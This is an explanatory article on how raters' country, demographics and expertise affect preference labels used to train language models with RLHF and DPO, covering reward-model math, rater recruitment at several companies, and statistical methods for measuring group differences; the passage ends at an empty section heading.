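# How rater background affects preference labels for model outputs in human feedback

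## How a preference label is made and used in training

A preference label records a person's judgment that one output of a language model is better than another, or the score a person gave an output. Developers train models on such labels because nobody can write a formula for a good answer to an open-ended question, but most people can say which of two answers they prefer. The people who judge the outputs are called raters (often "annotators" or "labelers" in the literature), and most are paid. They live in different countries, hold different beliefs and know different things. Researchers study how much those differences change the labels, and how much of that change carries over to the model.

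Background here means a rater's country and culture, demographic group (including age, gender, ethnicity and political leaning), and expertise in the subject of the prompt. These overlap. A hospice nurse in Manila and a software engineer in Ohio differ in all three, so if their labels disagree, nobody can tell from the labels which difference caused it.

Preference labels are used fairly late in a language model's training. The model first learns to predict the next word in a huge body of text. Developers then teach it to answer questions by having it imitate example answers, and after that they train it on preferences, most famously through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook last revised in September 2026, describes RLHF as central to training when ChatGPT appeared and as one of several components today,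 alongside heavy training on problems whose answers a program can check. RLHF mainly contributes to style and other qualities that are hard to quantify, and one would expect raters to differ on these.

Language models now do a good deal of the judging. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (Song, 2026) describes a shift from human raters to model judges, driven by cost and by low agreement among humans on complex tasks. The shift is incomplete. Lambert reports that synthetic preference labels do about as well as human ones in academic experiments, but leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage. Outsiders do not know what mixture of the two these laboratories use.

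### From a prompt to a label

Suppose a user asks a model to write a short condolence message to a colleague whose mother has died. The model produces two replies. Reply A reads, "I'm so sorry about your mother. Take whatever time you need, and let us handle things here." Reply B reads, "I'm so sorry about your mother. May God give you and your family strength, and may she rest in peace." Both are kind and do what the user asked. The pair is based on a hypothetical example in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025), in which one group of users wants a chatbot to affirm their faith after a loss and another wants a secular answer.

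*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) is still the fullest public account of what happens next. It describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, the 2022 model whose methods it reused for ChatGPT. More than 96% of the data was in English. Most of the prompts came from customers who had tried earlier versions of the model in a web interface, and raters wrote the rest. The rater therefore usually didn't know the person who had written the prompt and had to guess what that person wanted. The condolence request, for example, doesn't mention whether the colleague is devout, so the rater has to rely on their own sense of what people say to the bereaved.

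The candidate set is the two or more outputs a rater sees for one prompt. Developers usually sample them from the model they are training, or from a close relative of it, because labels on text like that model's own are more useful for improving it. OpenAI's raters ranked four to nine outputs per prompt. A ranking of K outputs yields K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so one rater's ranking for one prompt could add 6 to 36 comparisons to the data. These comparisons are far from independent, and when Ouyang and colleagues shuffled them together as if they were, the reward model overfitted after a single pass. They switched to processing all the pairs from a prompt as one unit.

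Many projects ask raters how strongly they prefer one reply over the other. A common format is a five-point scale from "A is much better" through a tie to "B is much better"; early work at Anthropic used eight points, which rules out ties. Before training, developers often reduce these ratings to a binary record of which reply the rater preferred, which discards much of this detail. A rater who finds Reply A slightly warmer then produces the same label as one who thinks it badly wrong that Reply B mentions God in a message to a colleague of unknown faith.

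Raters often disagree, even in a small, carefully trained pool. OpenAI's raters agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. This figure doesn't show how much of the disagreement came from carelessness, close calls, or real differences in taste.

### From labels to scores

Labels cover only the outputs that somebody judged, and training needs a verdict on outputs that nobody has seen yet. Developers therefore fit a reward model, usually a language model whose final layer they have replaced with one that outputs a single number. It takes in a prompt and a reply and returns a score, r. The link between scores and labels is a formula known as the Bradley–Terry model:

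P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

The function σ turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give a probability of one half, and the probability rises towards 1 as A's score rises above the other reply's. The predictions depend only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten points to every reply's score doesn't change them.

Fitting the reward model means choosing the scores that make the observed labels as probable as possible. In practice a training program minimises the quantity −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), averaged over all labelled pairs. Say that 100 raters compare the two condolence messages and 70 choose A. Writing d for the score difference, the average loss on this pair is

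−0.7 log σ(d) − 0.3 log(1 − σ(d))

and it reaches its minimum where σ(d) = 0.7. Solving for d gives ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. An even split would give a difference of 0, and a 90/10 split about 2.2.

Real datasets usually have a few labels for each of many pairs, rather than 100 labels for one pair. The reward model generalises across these pairs, so its score for Reply B depends on how raters treated other messages that mention God. If the rater pool as a whole favours secular consolation 70/30, the difference between the two replies' scores should still end up near 0.85.

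The formula contains a term for each reply but none for the rater, so it cannot distinguish random variation around a shared taste from disagreement between groups with opposite tastes. A 70/30 split can arise because every rater is unsure and picks A seven times in ten, or because 70 secular raters always pick A while 30 religious ones always pick B. The fitted difference is 0.85 in both cases.

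Ouyang and colleagues checked whether their reward models had merely learned the habits of individual raters. They split the raters into five groups, trained on four and tested on the fifth, rotating through the groups. The models predicted the preferences of raters they had trained on with 72.4% accuracy, and those of the held-out group with 69.6%. The small drop suggests that the models had learned more than individual habits. But all the raters had passed the same screening and worked from the same instructions, so the test is weak evidence of how well the scores would suit people who would not have passed that screening.

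### From scores to a trained model

The last step adjusts the language model so that it writes replies with high scores. Left to chase the score alone, it would drift into strange text on which the reward model is unreliable, so developers add a penalty for moving away from the starting point. The standard RLHF objective is to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here x is a prompt, y a reply, π the model in training and π_ref the reference, a frozen copy of the model as it was before this stage. E stands for the average over prompts and over the replies that π writes. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far π has moved from π_ref. It is the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over those same replies, and it equals zero when the two models are identical. The weight β sets how heavily this penalty counts against the reward, so a large β keeps the model near its starting point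 and a small one lets it move further to gain reward. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, add that the penalty helps preserve variety and stop the model from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer.

In practice, the reference is usually a model already trained to imitate example answers. Here, "base model" means either this model or the model before any such training, since both play the same role in the mathematics.

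This objective has an exact solution:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The optimal model's probabilities are proportional to the base model's probabilities times exp(r/β), and Z(x) is the sum that makes the probabilities for a prompt add up to one. To prove this, we divide the objective by −β, which turns maximising into minimising, and collect the terms. This leaves the KL divergence between π and the right-hand side of the equation, plus a quantity that does not depend on π. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when its two distributions match, so the best possible π is the right-hand side. Actual training only approximates this optimum.

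In the solution for the condolence messages, the trained model's odds of A over B equal the base model's odds multiplied by exp(0.85/β). With β = 1, the multiplier is about 2.3. If the base model writes A four times for every B, the odds rise from 4 to 1 to about 9 to 1, and A's share of the two rises from 80% to roughly 90%. With β below 1, the multiplier exceeds the raters' own odds of 70 to 30, so training can amplify a majority preference.

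The base model's probabilities and the raters' tastes therefore both shape the result, but the raters' scores can only multiply the probabilities the base model already assigns. If the base model never produces anything like Reply B, no score can make it appear. The two influences may also overlap, because r can include a bonus for typical text if raters like what is familiar.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) starts from the same solution and rearranges it so that a reply's score becomes β · log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) plus a term that cancels when two replies to the same prompt are compared. Substituting this score into the Bradley–Terry formula lets developers fit the language model directly to the labels, with the same optimum as RLHF and no separate reward model. DPO depends on the labels as much as RLHF does, so a 70/30 lean in the rater pool carries into training under either method.

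### Where a rater's background can enter

Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, divides the design of such a pipeline into decisions about which raters to select, how to instruct them, and how to validate and aggregate their work. Any of these decisions could have changed the condolence label, as could the choice of outputs or the act of judging them.

The first step in making preference labels is hiring raters. For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelance site Upwork and the data company Scale AI. In a pool of that size, replacing a handful of secular raters with religious ones could turn a 70/30 split into an even one, which would reduce the score difference from 0.85 to zero.

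The instructions given to raters also affect the label. The same rater may choose B when the guidelines ask for "the message you would rather receive" and A when they ask which message suits an office. The wording raises the question of what raters are for, and Coyne distinguishes three answers. Raters may extend the designers' own judgement to cases the designers have no time for, supply evidence about facts or about what a community thinks, or hold some authority of their own as representatives of the public. Coyne puts InstructGPT in the first group. The InstructGPT paper says that the model was aligned to the preferences of a specific group, mostly its raters and researchers, and does not claim alignment to broader human values. In work from the same year, Anthropic's researchers let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" largely as they saw fit, which Coyne reads as treating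 the crowdworkers as a source of evidence.

How to regard a rater's background depends on whom the rater is meant to represent. If raters stand in for the designers, a religious rater's vote for B is an error whenever the designers would have picked A, but if raters represent the public, that vote is what the exercise was meant to collect. It is less clear whether instructions can override background at all. Lambert lists as an open question whether professional raters follow the preferences they are told to apply or their own values.

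Raters can only express a preference between the responses they are shown. If the model had offered two secular messages, a rater who wanted a prayer would still have had to choose one of them, and the label would not show that they wanted a prayer. Zhang and colleagues' central argument is that training cannot pick up a preference if the comparisons never contain it.

Raters' backgrounds affect labels most directly, and are hardest to observe, when raters judge the replies. A religious upbringing might lead a rater to find Reply B warm and Reply A impersonal. A bereavement counsellor might object to a phrase that other raters pass over. *Label from Somewhere* (2026) points out that researchers generally reconstruct such influences afterwards, either by sorting raters into preset categories or by inferring their standpoint from patterns in their labels. They seldom ask raters to explain how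 their social position shaped a particular choice.

The last step is to combine the labels. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), an open dataset from NVIDIA, collected three to five independent judgements per item. It discarded an item if even the three closest judgements lay more than two points apart, on the grounds that the task was too subjective or that raters had missed something. This rule is sensible if disagreement is noise, but if disagreement reflects raters' backgrounds, the rule is most likely to discard the items where background matters most. Its effect also depends on the number of raters. One strong dissent among three raters is enough to remove the condolence pair, but the pair stays in if five raters split three to two and the three agree exactly.

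Outsiders can seldom check any of this for the models that people use. Chalkidis (2025), in *Decoding Alignment*, reviewed the public documentation for OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Gemma, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen. The companies mostly disclosed how they set up the comparison task, but much less about how they chose and trained their raters or how the raters' backgrounds might have influenced the data.

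## Who the raters are and how they are selected

The fullest public descriptions of rater pools date from 2022, when OpenAI and Anthropic each explained how they had hired raters for an early assistant. OpenAI tested whether candidates agreed with its researchers, while Anthropic looked at how well candidates wrote.

### Two pools from 2022

OpenAI screened candidates for InstructGPT in four ways, which Ouyang and colleagues describe in an appendix. Candidates flagged sensitive text, meaning anything likely to stir strong negative feelings, and ranked several outputs for the same prompt. Researchers did both tasks themselves and compared the candidates' answers with their own. Candidates also wrote replies to delicate prompts, and the researchers scored the replies from 1 to 7. Finally, candidates named the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise sensitive speech.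 OpenAI asked this because it wanted a team that could collectively cover many groups but could not legally hire by demographic criteria. It made the final choice subjectively, with soft cutoffs of 75% agreement on flagging and ranking and 6 out of 7 for the written replies.

Nineteen of the roughly 40 raters answered a voluntary survey about themselves. Of these, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, or about four, four and three people. Seven other nationalities had one rater each. About three-quarters were under 35, and almost nine in ten had a university degree. Nineteen people are too few for the percentages to be reliable, and the raters who didn't reply may have differed from those who did.

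OpenAI's screening test didn't visibly make its raters more like-minded, although one would expect it to. The screened raters agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, while a second group, hired from the same vendors without screening, agreed 77.3% of the time. The comparison is loose, since the unscreened raters produced no training data and agreeing with one another is different from agreeing with OpenAI.

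*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes how Anthropic chose its raters. The company invited US workers who held the "Master" qualification on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. It had also tried the site's general and international workforce and found the quality considerably lower, though it based this on spot-checks, not a systematic study. Roughly 20 prolific workers supplied about 80% of the data. Researchers read their conversations with the model and kept working with those whose dialogues were sophisticated and varied, because they conjectured that people who write well also judge well. They vetted further raters on Upwork in a similar way. They never filtered raters by agreement with researchers, and later found that the two groups had made the same choice only about 63% of the time.

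In a survey of 115 general workers and 28 selected ones, 35% of the general workers had no college degree, compared with 18% of the selected ones. Sixteen percent of the general workers were 55 or older, but none of the selected ones were. If Anthropic had drawn 28 people at random from the general workers, the chance of getting nobody over 54 would have been less than 1%. Anthropic does not report selecting on age, so the age gap probably came from the search for good writers, from the workers' willingness to take on more tasks, or from Upwork, which supplied about half of the selected group.

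Even rater pools from a single country can differ a good deal in racial makeup. Anthropic's general group was 82% white and 9% Black. The US raters who labelled a Google chatbot's replies for safety were 41% white and 27% Black, according to *LaMDA* (2022).

### The move to specialists

In 2022, most raters were generalists. OpenAI told its raters to skip prompts that needed expertise they lacked, and some used a translation service to judge simple requests in languages they didn't speak. This became less practical as people began giving models harder tasks. *HelpSteer3-Preference* argues that such tasks need specialist raters. It notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring specialists in 2025, even though they had the strongest models.

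NVIDIA's own pool for that dataset had over 6,400 raters from 77 countries and regions. It was really four pools with different entry requirements:

| Tasks | Share of dataset | Requirement for raters | Most common locations of raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 46% | No specialist requirement | US 57%, UK 17%, Canada 11% |
| Science and mathematics | 12% | Relevant degree | US 59%, UK 17%, Canada 10% |
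| Code | 22% | Work experience in software engineering | US 25%, India 20%, Egypt 15% |
| Multilingual | 20% | Fluency in the language | China 13%, South Korea 7%, Taiwan 6% |

Most of the geographical range comes from the last two rows. For the general and scientific tasks, which make up 58% of the data, about 85% of the raters lived in the United States, Britain or Canada. NVIDIA's conference slides for *HelpSteer3-Preference* give the number of countries as more than 80 and describe the raters as reflecting "global preferences". That description fits the dataset as a whole much better than it fits individual labels. An English request for a condolence message, for example, would have gone to the general pool, where 3% of raters lived in India and fewer than 0.05% lived in Egypt.

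OpenAI's current practice is known mainly through a leak. Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, reports that the company is hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations. A contractor picks a task from a dashboard, reads the user's prompt, summarises what the user seems to want, and rates and critiques a set of replies. Under OpenAI's guide, replies should be "clear, natural and appropriately warm". Contractors also train the model to flatter users less and to avoid presenting itself as a person.

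These raters sometimes know more about the user than OpenAI's raters did in 2022. A summary above the prompt may describe what the person has used ChatGPT for and, occasionally, where they live. That could help with the condolence message, because a rater who learns that the user lives in a devout country may be more likely to prefer a reply that mentions God. But the rater still has to judge how much warmth is appropriate there. Letting contractors choose their tasks adds another kind of selection, since they may favour subjects they like or know.

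### Selection that nobody intends

A company can ignore its raters' religion and age and still end up with a lopsided pool, most clearly because of language. NVIDIA sensibly matched raters to the language of the prompt, but this means that mostly American and British raters judge English prompts, wherever the user lives. Raters also had to justify each choice in 10 to 50 English words, so even those judging Korean or Polish apparently needed some English. Under the guidelines, raters had to assume that the user was fluent in English too, so an English reply to a Chinese prompt lost two points for clarity, while a Japanese reply lost four.

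Screening candidates against the developers' answers can change the religious makeup of the rater pool even if nobody asks candidates their religion. In a hypothetical test of 20 questions with a pass mark of 15, four questions depend on attitudes to religion. Secular candidates match the secular researchers on each question with probability 0.8. Religious candidates do the same on 16 questions, but match on the other four with probability 0.3. If the answers are independent, about 80% of the secular candidates pass and only 40% of the religious ones. If 70% of applicants were secular, 82% of those who passed would be. If every rater then chose between the two condolence messages along religious lines, the score difference would rise from 0.85 to about 1.5. OpenAI's cutoff was softer and was one criterion among several, so the effect there may have been much smaller.

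Anthropic noticed a related problem when it had raters review each other's conversations. Raters who often discussed difficult topics tended to get lower agreement scores, because choosing between two replies gets harder as the conversation gets more sophisticated. A company that dropped the raters with the lowest agreement scores would therefore lose some of its most thoughtful ones. This is also a reason to be cautious about high agreement figures. The raters for *HelpSteer3-Preference* reached a weighted Cohen's kappa of 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. NVIDIA credits strict recruitment, the removal of underperforming raters and the removal of outlying labels, the last of which raises agreement by definition.

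Written guidelines change what the remaining raters can express. NVIDIA ranked the criteria, with overall helpfulness first and correctness second, and told raters who considered two replies tied to lean slightly towards the shorter one. The secular condolence message is three words shorter than the religious one, so a rater who considered them tied would have recorded a slight preference for the secular one. Raters also had to explain their helpfulness scores without first-person statements such as "I think that...". Someone who found a reply cold because of how their family mourns would have had to describe the coldness as a property of the reply. Raters had to skip requests for medical, legal or financial advice, so the data can't show how background affects preferences on those subjects.

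The guidelines given to raters can also affect how the trained model behaves. Ouyang and colleagues noticed that InstructGPT hedged too much, sometimes listing several possible answers to a simple question. They suspected this was partly because they had told raters to reward epistemic humility. If so, some of the preferences that seem to be the raters' own come from whoever wrote the instructions.

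How raters are paid affects who contributes labels and how many. Anthropic's selected raters came from Mechanical Turk and Upwork in similar numbers, but the Mechanical Turk workers usually supplied 80–85% of the week's comparisons. They were paid per task, which encouraged quick conversations, and they opted in to more work. Upwork raters could earn by the hour. Under payment per task, every extra minute lowers a rater's hourly earnings, which presumably favours people who read English fast and have long stretches of free time. Anthropic tried to keep pay well above California's minimum wage and raised the rate for slower tasks, which would have reduced this pressure without removing it.

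A few people may supply most of the labels. A standard measure of this concentration is the effective number of raters, 1/Σpᵢ², where pᵢ is the share of labels from rater i. If 20 people supply 80% of the labels and another 100 supply the rest, with equal shares within each group, the sum is 20 × 0.04² + 100 × 0.002², or 0.0324, and the effective number is about 31. The labels from these 120 people are about as concentrated as if 31 people had contributed equally.

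With so few effective raters, chance can skew the result even when recruitment is fair. Suppose 70% of the population would choose the secular condolence message. In a random pool with an effective size of 31, the share choosing it has a standard deviation of about 8 percentage points, so it could easily be 62% or 78%. Those shares correspond to score differences of 0.49 and 1.27. With 6,400 raters who contributed equally, the standard deviation would be about half a percentage point. A larger pool doesn't reduce bias in who applies or who passes the test.

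### Which pool suits which role

Whether any of this selection is a fault depends on the raters' role. Coyne's three roles (extending the designers' judgement, supplying evidence, and holding authority) require different people and different ways of checking their work.

Raters whose job is to extend the designers' judgement should be good at predicting what the designers would say, so it is right to test them against the designers' answers and reasonable to drop those who diverge. Coyne accepts that such a pool will probably lean towards people who resemble the designers, and considers complaints about representation misplaced here. The InstructGPT pool suggests that raters don't strictly need to resemble the designers, since OpenAI used screening, detailed instructions and a shared chat room to get a team that included many Filipino and Bangladeshi graduates to apply its researchers' judgement.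 For the condolence message, this pool would consist of people who know what tone the company wants.

Raters can supply two kinds of evidence, which need different pools. For a factual question, such as whether a program works, raters should have the relevant expertise, although experts and lay people don't always disagree in the way one might expect. Agreement among the expert raters is a reasonable sign of quality. If the question is what a community thinks, the usual choice is a representative sample, and disagreement within it is part of the finding. Coyne adds that some harms may be visible only to people in a position to suffer them, in which case the pool needs a wide range of people even if the proportions don't match the population. A bereavement counsellor, a random sample of office workers and a panel chosen to include several faiths could all supply evidence about different aspects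 of the condolence message.

Authority is the most demanding role for raters. Raters who have it settle the question because of who they are, and the designers have reason to follow their verdict even when they think it is mistaken. Coyne argues that a lone rater has no such authority, but that a group might if it is a random or representative selection of the public and the company has agreed to be bound by its decisions, as a kind of "mini-legislature". He thinks such a group could be independent even though the company hires the raters, writes their instructions and can dismiss them, because governments create agencies with real independence from themselves. This shows that the arrangement is possible, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had anything close to it in 2022. OpenAI's researchers ruled on edge cases in the chat room, and Anthropic's discussed difficult cases with raters over Slack.

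Some of the roles given to raters conflict. If a company selects raters because they agree with its designers, it cannot also claim that they speak independently for the public. Coyne finds milder conflicts in both of the 2022 projects. OpenAI chose raters partly for their self-described ability to recognise what offends particular groups, which makes sense only if they know something the researchers don't. Anthropic discussed hard cases with its raters, so their labels reflected less of their own judgement. Coyne proposes splitting the work so that each kind of question gets a suitable pool of raters and suitable instructions.

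*HelpSteer3-Preference* is well designed for code and science, where a qualified rater's judgment can often be right or wrong. It is a weaker guide to what people around the world prefer in a condolence message, because it filters out strong disagreement and draws most of its general raters from three countries. Representation was a consideration in recruiting raters for a few research datasets, including PRISM and Community Alignment.

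### What companies do not disclose

Much of the evidence above comes from papers about a 2022 model, a 2022 research project and an open dataset. For the models most people use, companies rarely publish how many raters they use, where the raters live, who failed the screening, or what share of the labels the busiest raters supply. Even OpenAI's 2022 paper gives the screening cutoffs but does not describe the candidates who missed them. Coyne notes that companies' reasons for such choices are often partial or unstated.

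The disclosures that followed the leak about OpenAI's contractors mostly concern users' privacy. Constantin (2026), in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*, reports that OpenAI didn't answer when a journalist asked where it tells users that humans may read their chats, and pointed to a help page only after the story appeared. Anthropic confirmed that it uses human review for users who opt in, and Google's Gemini carries a notice that humans review some saved chats. Users can learn from these disclosures that someone may read their conversations, but not what kind of person will decide which reply was better.

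In some cases the developer may not know either, because an outside vendor recruits and trains the raters. NVIDIA used Scale AI for its general, scientific and code tasks and a company called Translated for the multilingual ones. Scale AI's raters tended to call one reply clearly better, while Translated's more often chose "slightly better". NVIDIA could only hypothesize that Scale AI had trained its raters, openly or implicitly, to give stronger verdicts, or that the multilingual prompts were easier. Someone who had only the labels could easily mistake the difference for a cultural one.

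## How to measure the effect of rater background

The gap between Scale AI's and Translated's raters is hard to interpret because the two groups judged different prompts. Statistical methods can only partly correct for this, and it is much easier to avoid when designing the study.

### Who judges what

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) presents a public dataset of feedback from 1,500 English-speaking online workers around the world. The workers wrote their own prompts and scored replies from up to four models on a scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect". Letting people choose their own questions is realistic, but it makes groups hard to compare. For example, older raters might ask about medication and younger ones about job applications. A model that is strong on medicine would then look like the older raters' favourite, even if both age groups would give any particular reply the same score.

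HUMAINE, in which people in the United States and Britain compared 28 models, has a milder form of the problem (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026, *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*). The study sent each participant's messages to two models at once, so both answered the same questions. But participants chose the topic, so a difference between age groups may partly reflect what each group talked about.

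The alternative is to have every group judge the same outputs. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, gave American and German participants replies from a shared set of 1,761. Each person rated only five, so the mix of replies was the same across groups only on average. One group can get harder items by chance, a confounder that *Robustness and Confounders in the Demographic Alignment of LLMs with Human Perceptions* (2024) recommends checking for. The German text was also machine-translated and then checked, so some of the gap between countries could come from the wording.

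In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people rate the same 150 prompts for harm. This removes differences in topic completely, but the results depend on which prompts the researchers picked. They deliberately favoured borderline prompts, so the raters probably disagreed more than they would over ordinary requests.

### Agreement within and between groups

Krippendorff's alpha, like Cohen's kappa, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for what chance would produce:

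α = 1 − D_o/D_e

D_o is the observed disagreement between pairs of raters who judged the same item. D_e is the disagreement expected if the same labels were randomly reassigned among the items.

When one label dominates, the correction for chance can sharply lower alpha even though raters agree just as often. Suppose pairs of raters disagree on 10% of conversations. If half of all labels are "safe" and half "unsafe", chance alone would produce 50% disagreement, and alpha is 0.8. If 95% of the labels are "safe", chance alone would produce only 9.5% disagreement, and alpha falls to about −0.05. In *GRASP*, Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023) found an alpha of around 0.2 for DICES-350, a set of 350 chatbot conversations that 104 Americans had all rated for safety, while simpler measures showed much more agreement. They suspect that alpha overcorrected for the two-to-one ratio of safe to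 unsafe verdicts.

Alpha within a group also doesn't measure whether that group's ratings differ from another's. In Ali and colleagues' data, alpha for toxicity ratings was 0.38 among both women and men, yet men gave lower ratings. Across the groups they compared, alpha ranged from 0.33 to 0.44, so people who shared a gender, ethnicity or political leaning still disagreed a great deal.

Researchers can compare groups with a version of the coefficient from *Cross-replication Reliability* (2021), which pairs each rater only with raters from the other group. Prabhakaran and colleagues divide a group's internal alpha by this cross-group figure. A ratio above 1 means that members agree more with one another than with outsiders. In DICES-350, the ratio was 0.218/0.173, or 1.26, for white men and 0.073/0.134, or about 0.54, for Asian women. The second result suggests that the category combines people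 with quite different views, but the data include only nine Asian women, so a few unusual raters could have produced it.

### Separating groups from individuals

Regression can estimate the size and direction of a group difference. For ratings on a scale, a suitable choice is an ordinal mixed-effects model:

P(score ≤ k) = σ(c_k − g − a − b)

Here g is the combined effect of the rater's groups, a is the individual rater's tendency to give high or low scores, and b is the item's tendency to receive them. The cutoffs c_k let the step from 1 to 2 differ in size from the step from 4 to 5. Ali and colleagues used a model of this kind, with group terms for country, gender, age, politics and ethnicity.

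The results are easy to misread because the coefficients describe odds. Ali and colleagues report that men rated replies 18% less toxic than women did. If the 18% refers to odds, as is usual for such models, then when a woman has a 50% chance of scoring a reply above some cutoff, a man has about a 45% chance, a gap of 5 percentage points.

Regression terms for individual raters and items matter because a lenient person who scores 100 replies is still only one member of their group. *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025) compared a plain regression with one that allowed for variation among raters and tweets, and found no significant effect of gender in the second.

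In *PluriHarms*, Li and colleagues tested 13 rater traits, including education, politics and experience of online abuse, and found that ten significantly predicted harm ratings. Their model had a random effect for each prompt but none for each rater, so it greatly overstated how much 15,000 ratings from 100 people can show about those people. Some of the ten results may therefore be due to chance. The traits explained only 2.3% of the variance in ratings, or 6.9% with interactions between them. Li and colleagues say that most of the variance comes from the prompts, which limits how much any rater trait could explain. Even so, knowing a rater's demographic group and psychological profile helps little in predicting a single rating.

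Regression estimates are also harder to interpret when rater traits are correlated. Conservative raters in *PluriHarms* tended to be more religious, so if a model includes politics but leaves out religion, its estimate of the effect of politics will also include the effect of religion.

### Group adjustments in the Bradley–Terry model

A hierarchical version of the Bradley–Terry model adds the missing term for the rater by giving each group its own adjustment to the shared scores. Suppose the secular condolence message scores 0.4 higher than the religious one overall, with an adjustment of +0.6 to that difference among secular raters and −0.6 among religious ones:

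- Secular raters: σ(0.4 + 0.6) = σ(1.0), so 73% choose the secular message.
- Religious raters: σ(0.4 − 0.6) = σ(−0.2), so 45% do.

With equal numbers of each, 59% of all raters choose the secular message. An ordinary Bradley–Terry model would turn this into a score difference of 0.37. That is close to the shared value, but it doesn't show that most religious raters prefer the other message.

Petrova and colleagues use this structure for HUMAINE. Each of the 28 models has a shared score plus adjustments for the rater's age, ethnicity and politics. Their formula also allows ties. Without ties, a difference of 0.5 on their scale has the same effect as a difference of 1.0 on the scale used here. Researchers can attach adjustments to a property of the text instead, such as how typical it is.

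HUMAINE has between 1,848 and 2,636 comparisons for each demographic group. Its 28 models make 378 possible pairs, so each group would have judged each pair only five to seven times if the comparisons were spread evenly. The statistical model therefore uses partial pooling, which keeps group adjustments small unless the data support larger ones. This prevents a few unusual votes from producing a large difference between groups, but it can also shrink a real difference.

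HUMAINE adds its adjustments together. A young Asian conservative gets one adjustment for being young, one for being Asian and one for being conservative, but none for the combination. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (2023) used multilevel models that let the effect of one trait depend on another. It found, for instance, that education had a distinctive effect among Indigenous raters, which an additive model cannot represent.

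### From the raters to a population

Once researchers have a separate estimate for each group, they can use post-stratification to reweight the estimates to match a population. If 80% of the population is secular and 20% religious, the share preferring the secular condolence message becomes 0.8 × 73% + 0.2 × 45%, or about 67%, compared with 59% in the evenly split pool. HUMAINE does the same with scores, using census figures for the United States and Britain.

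Reweighting by religion assumes that religious paid raters have the same tastes as religious people in general. If the raters are younger, more educated or more comfortable with technology, reweighting by religion won't correct for that. Researchers can only adjust for traits that they recorded and whose distribution in the population they know. Petrova and colleagues cite the availability of census data as one reason for keeping to two countries.

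Heavy weighting also makes estimates less precise. If 50 of 1,000 raters are religious and have to represent 30% of the population, each of them counts about eight times as much as a secular rater. By a standard formula, the weighted sample is only as informative as about 430 equally weighted people. PRISM reduced this problem during recruitment by matching a sample of 300 people in each of Britain and the United States to the census on age, gender and ethnicity.

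Post-stratification also requires choosing a target population. A country's adults, a company's users and the people likely to receive a condolence message are different groups, and weighting the same labels to match each group could produce a different winner.

### How many judgements a comparison needs

A rough formula gives the number of independent judgements needed from each group to detect a difference between two preference rates, p₁ and p₂:

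n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The constant corresponds to the usual 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power, so a study of the size the formula gives would detect a real difference four times out of five. For a 5-point difference near 50%, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.5/0.0025, or about 1,570 judgements per group. Detecting a 10-point difference takes about 390 per group, and detecting the gap between 73% and 45% in the condolence example takes about 45. With 300 people per country and one judgement each, a study could reliably detect only differences of about 11 points or more.

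These figures assume independent judgements. Someone who dislikes religious language in one reply will probably dislike it in the next, so their second judgement adds less information than a new person's first. The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures how alike one person's judgements are. If everyone gives m judgements, dividing the total by 1 + (m − 1)ρ gives the equivalent number of independent judgements. With 40 judgements per rater and a ρ of 0.1, the divisor is 4.9, so each group needs about 7,700 judgements, from roughly 190 people, to match 1,570 independent ones.

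Collecting more judgements from the same raters eventually stops helping. With a ρ of 0.1, 20 raters can never provide more information than 200 independent judgements, however many replies they judge. A pool the size of InstructGPT's, split into two groups of 20, therefore couldn't reliably detect a 5-point difference between the groups, even with more judgements per rater.

The value of ρ varies by task, and few studies report it. To show how much ρ could matter, the table assumes a value of 0.1 throughout and equal numbers of judgements per rater.

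| Dataset | Raters | Judgements per rater | Total judgements | Equivalent independent judgements if ρ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PluriHarms | 100 | 150 | 15,000 | about 940 |
| DICES-350 | 104 | 350 | 36,400 | about 1,000 |
| Ali and colleagues, per quality rated | 1,095 | 5 | 5,475 | about 3,900 |
| PRISM | 1,500 | about 46 | 68,371 | about 12,500 |
| HUMAINE, overall winner | 23,404 | about 1 | about 24,000 | about 24,000 |

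These totals combine all groups, so the number for each group is smaller. DICES-350 has more than six times as many judgements as Ali and colleagues' data but may be less informative about group differences, because those judgements come from only 104 people. It does show much more precisely how those people disagree about particular conversations.

Testing many groups also raises the risk of false positives. Even if no group differs from any other, 20 independent tests at the 5% level have a 64% chance of producing at least one "significant" result. Prabhakaran and colleagues used permutation tests, which randomly reassign the raters' demographic profiles while leaving each person's labels intact. An effect is significant if few of these shuffled datasets produce one as large. They then applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which sets stricter thresholds to limit the expected share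 of false findings among the significant results. For DICES-350, 17 results were significant before the correction and two afterwards. Chance alone would be unlikely to produce 17, so there probably are group differences in the data, but it is hard to say which of the 17 are real.

### Do labels record preferences?

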